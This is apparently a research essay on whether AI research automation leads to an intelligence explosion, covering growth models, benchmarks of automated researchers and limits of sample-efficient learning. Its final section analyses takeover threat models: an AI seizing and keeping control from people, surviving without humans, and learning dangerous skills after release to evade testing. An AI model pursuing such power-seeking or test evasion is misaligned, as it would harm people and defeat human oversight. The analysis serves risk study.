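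A learning method that AI systems developed on computer tasks might fail in the outside world. Forethought answers that a training method can work in domains where a network it trained does not. AlphaZero's method, for example, works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

A simple model shows why Forethought expects progress to accelerate. Let $R$ be the total research done so far and $S$ the quality of AI software. Suppose that $S = R^r$, and that better software does research proportionally faster, so $dR/dt = S/k$, where $k$ stands for obstacles such as a shortage of data. The growth rate of software quality is then

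$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{r}{k}R^{\,r-1}$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, growth keeps speeding up as research accumulates. A larger $k$ slows every stage but doesn't stop the acceleration. In Forethought's example, one step takes six months instead of four, and another takes six weeks instead of one month. Forethought would be surprised if problems with data more than doubled the total time.

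That conclusion depends on $k$ staying constant, and it might not. Current models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that discuss or use them. When an AI system invents a new method, no such material exists, and a model that learns slowly can't master the method from one paper. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax" and thinks it is about the same for each new method. But if each new method is further than the last from anything people have written about, the tax could grow, and the acceleration could stop.

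A shortage of computation could also stop it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the fixed number of chips available for experiments and the months training can take, though it finds plausible ways around both. Some improvements work well only when developers increase computation and data. If progress would be half as fast without those increases, $r$ would halve. An $r$ of 1.4, for example, would fall to 0.7, and growth would slow over time.

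### How good are automated researchers?

OpenAI publishes the best measurements of the first stage. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. The results vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79 percent success rate at monitoring training runs but a 75 percent failure rate at writing code for running models.

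Doubling in seven months is fast, but the 46 percent figure covers tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent could do them. It doesn't show that agents can do 46 percent of AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of the delegated work.

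Models do poorly when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would reach 60 percent about one time in 25. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

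Good research judgment may require sample-efficient learning, because researchers develop it from a small number of projects and have to update it as the field changes. A commenter under Forethought's article suggests that research may not accelerate much until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. In that case, less efficient systems couldn't start the process that is supposed to replace them. Forethought expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research where there is little data. Without people, it thinks AI systems could compensate with constant testing and much more thinking time.

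The search for a sample-efficient learner may need less judgment than most research because its results are easy to measure. An automated researcher can train a model on 100 million tokens, as in the Slowrun competition, and immediately see whether the loss falls. Thousands of agents could test ideas this way, even if many of the ideas were bad. But they could make rapid progress in lowering the loss without finding the kind of learner Byrnes has in mind, one that picks up new tasks quickly.

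The automated route is a serious reason not to assume the data gap will cause a long delay. However, the evidence so far shows agents getting much better at carrying out research but not at choosing what to research, and Forethought itself says a lack of data might significantly delay the first stage.

### How much better than people a learner could be

Human sample efficiency is unlikely to be the limit for AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far AI software could improve before it reached physical limits, though they measure computation instead of data. They assume that GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$ operations to train, so matching the efficiency of a human lifetime of learning would mean training with 100,000 times less computation.

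They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on people, because humans spend little of their lives in focused study and learn little from much of what they see and hear, and because evolution had to build brains from living cells by blind search. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

Davidson and colleagues describe this as a rough note, and both parts are doubtful. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-6, but the largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's data used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, only 500 times the estimate for a person. The upper part is harder to believe. An improvement of 13 orders of magnitude would reduce $10^{29}$ operations to $10^{16}$, enough to train a network the size of GPT-3 on about 10,000 tokens. To learn with so little computation, a learner would need a tiny network, almost no data,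 or both.

In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes the bolder suggestion that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He assumes an ideal Bayesian learner with an excellent prior and an enormous amount of computation.

Three frames contain a lot of data, but very little of it bears on relativity. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, while a webcam image is perhaps a thousand pixels tall. The frames therefore couldn't show that relativity was the better theory, and Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would have thought of it. Better learning can reduce the data needed to find a general rule, but it can't replace missing measurements.

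*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* doubts that people leave so much room for improvement. It argues that programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the game *Doom*, quickly got close to the best possible software for each generation of hardware despite supposed human biases. But Carmack could test a program in minutes on a machine he understood. Nobody understands learning algorithms that well, and the savings that Slowrun entrants found within weeks suggest that today's methods are well short of the best possible.

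### Which dangers need fast learning

Many dangers don't require a better learner, so the data gap doesn't protect against them. Code is plentiful and a program can check whether an attack worked, so developers can use current methods to train a model to find security flaws. Attackers also benefit from the economics Patel describes, because the same flaw may exist on millions of computers. Fraud, propaganda and mass surveillance are similarly repetitive. An agent with access to important systems can do serious damage by misunderstanding an instruction, without learning anything new.

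To take control from people and keep it, an AI system would need to learn much more, including how to run power stations and chip factories, repair machines it had never seen and respond to opponents who kept changing their defences. Byrnes expects a fast learner to need very little preparation before it could survive without us. He therefore isn't reassured by the argument that an AI system that wiped out humanity would soon fail too because nobody would maintain its equipment. That argument is stronger for current models, which are still poor at physical work.

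However, a model that needs many examples to learn a skill can sometimes still learn it quickly. If a skill takes a million attempts to learn, 10,000 copies can learn it in a day by making 100 attempts each, provided developers can combine what the copies learn. This works for programming or for tasks in a good simulator, but much less well for seizing power, because the first few failures would alert people.

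Fast learning would also make AI systems harder to test. Developers can test a model with fixed parameters before they release it, even if the tests miss some of its abilities. A system that keeps learning, like the kind Byrnes expects, might fail a test of a dangerous skill in the laboratory and then learn that skill a week after release.
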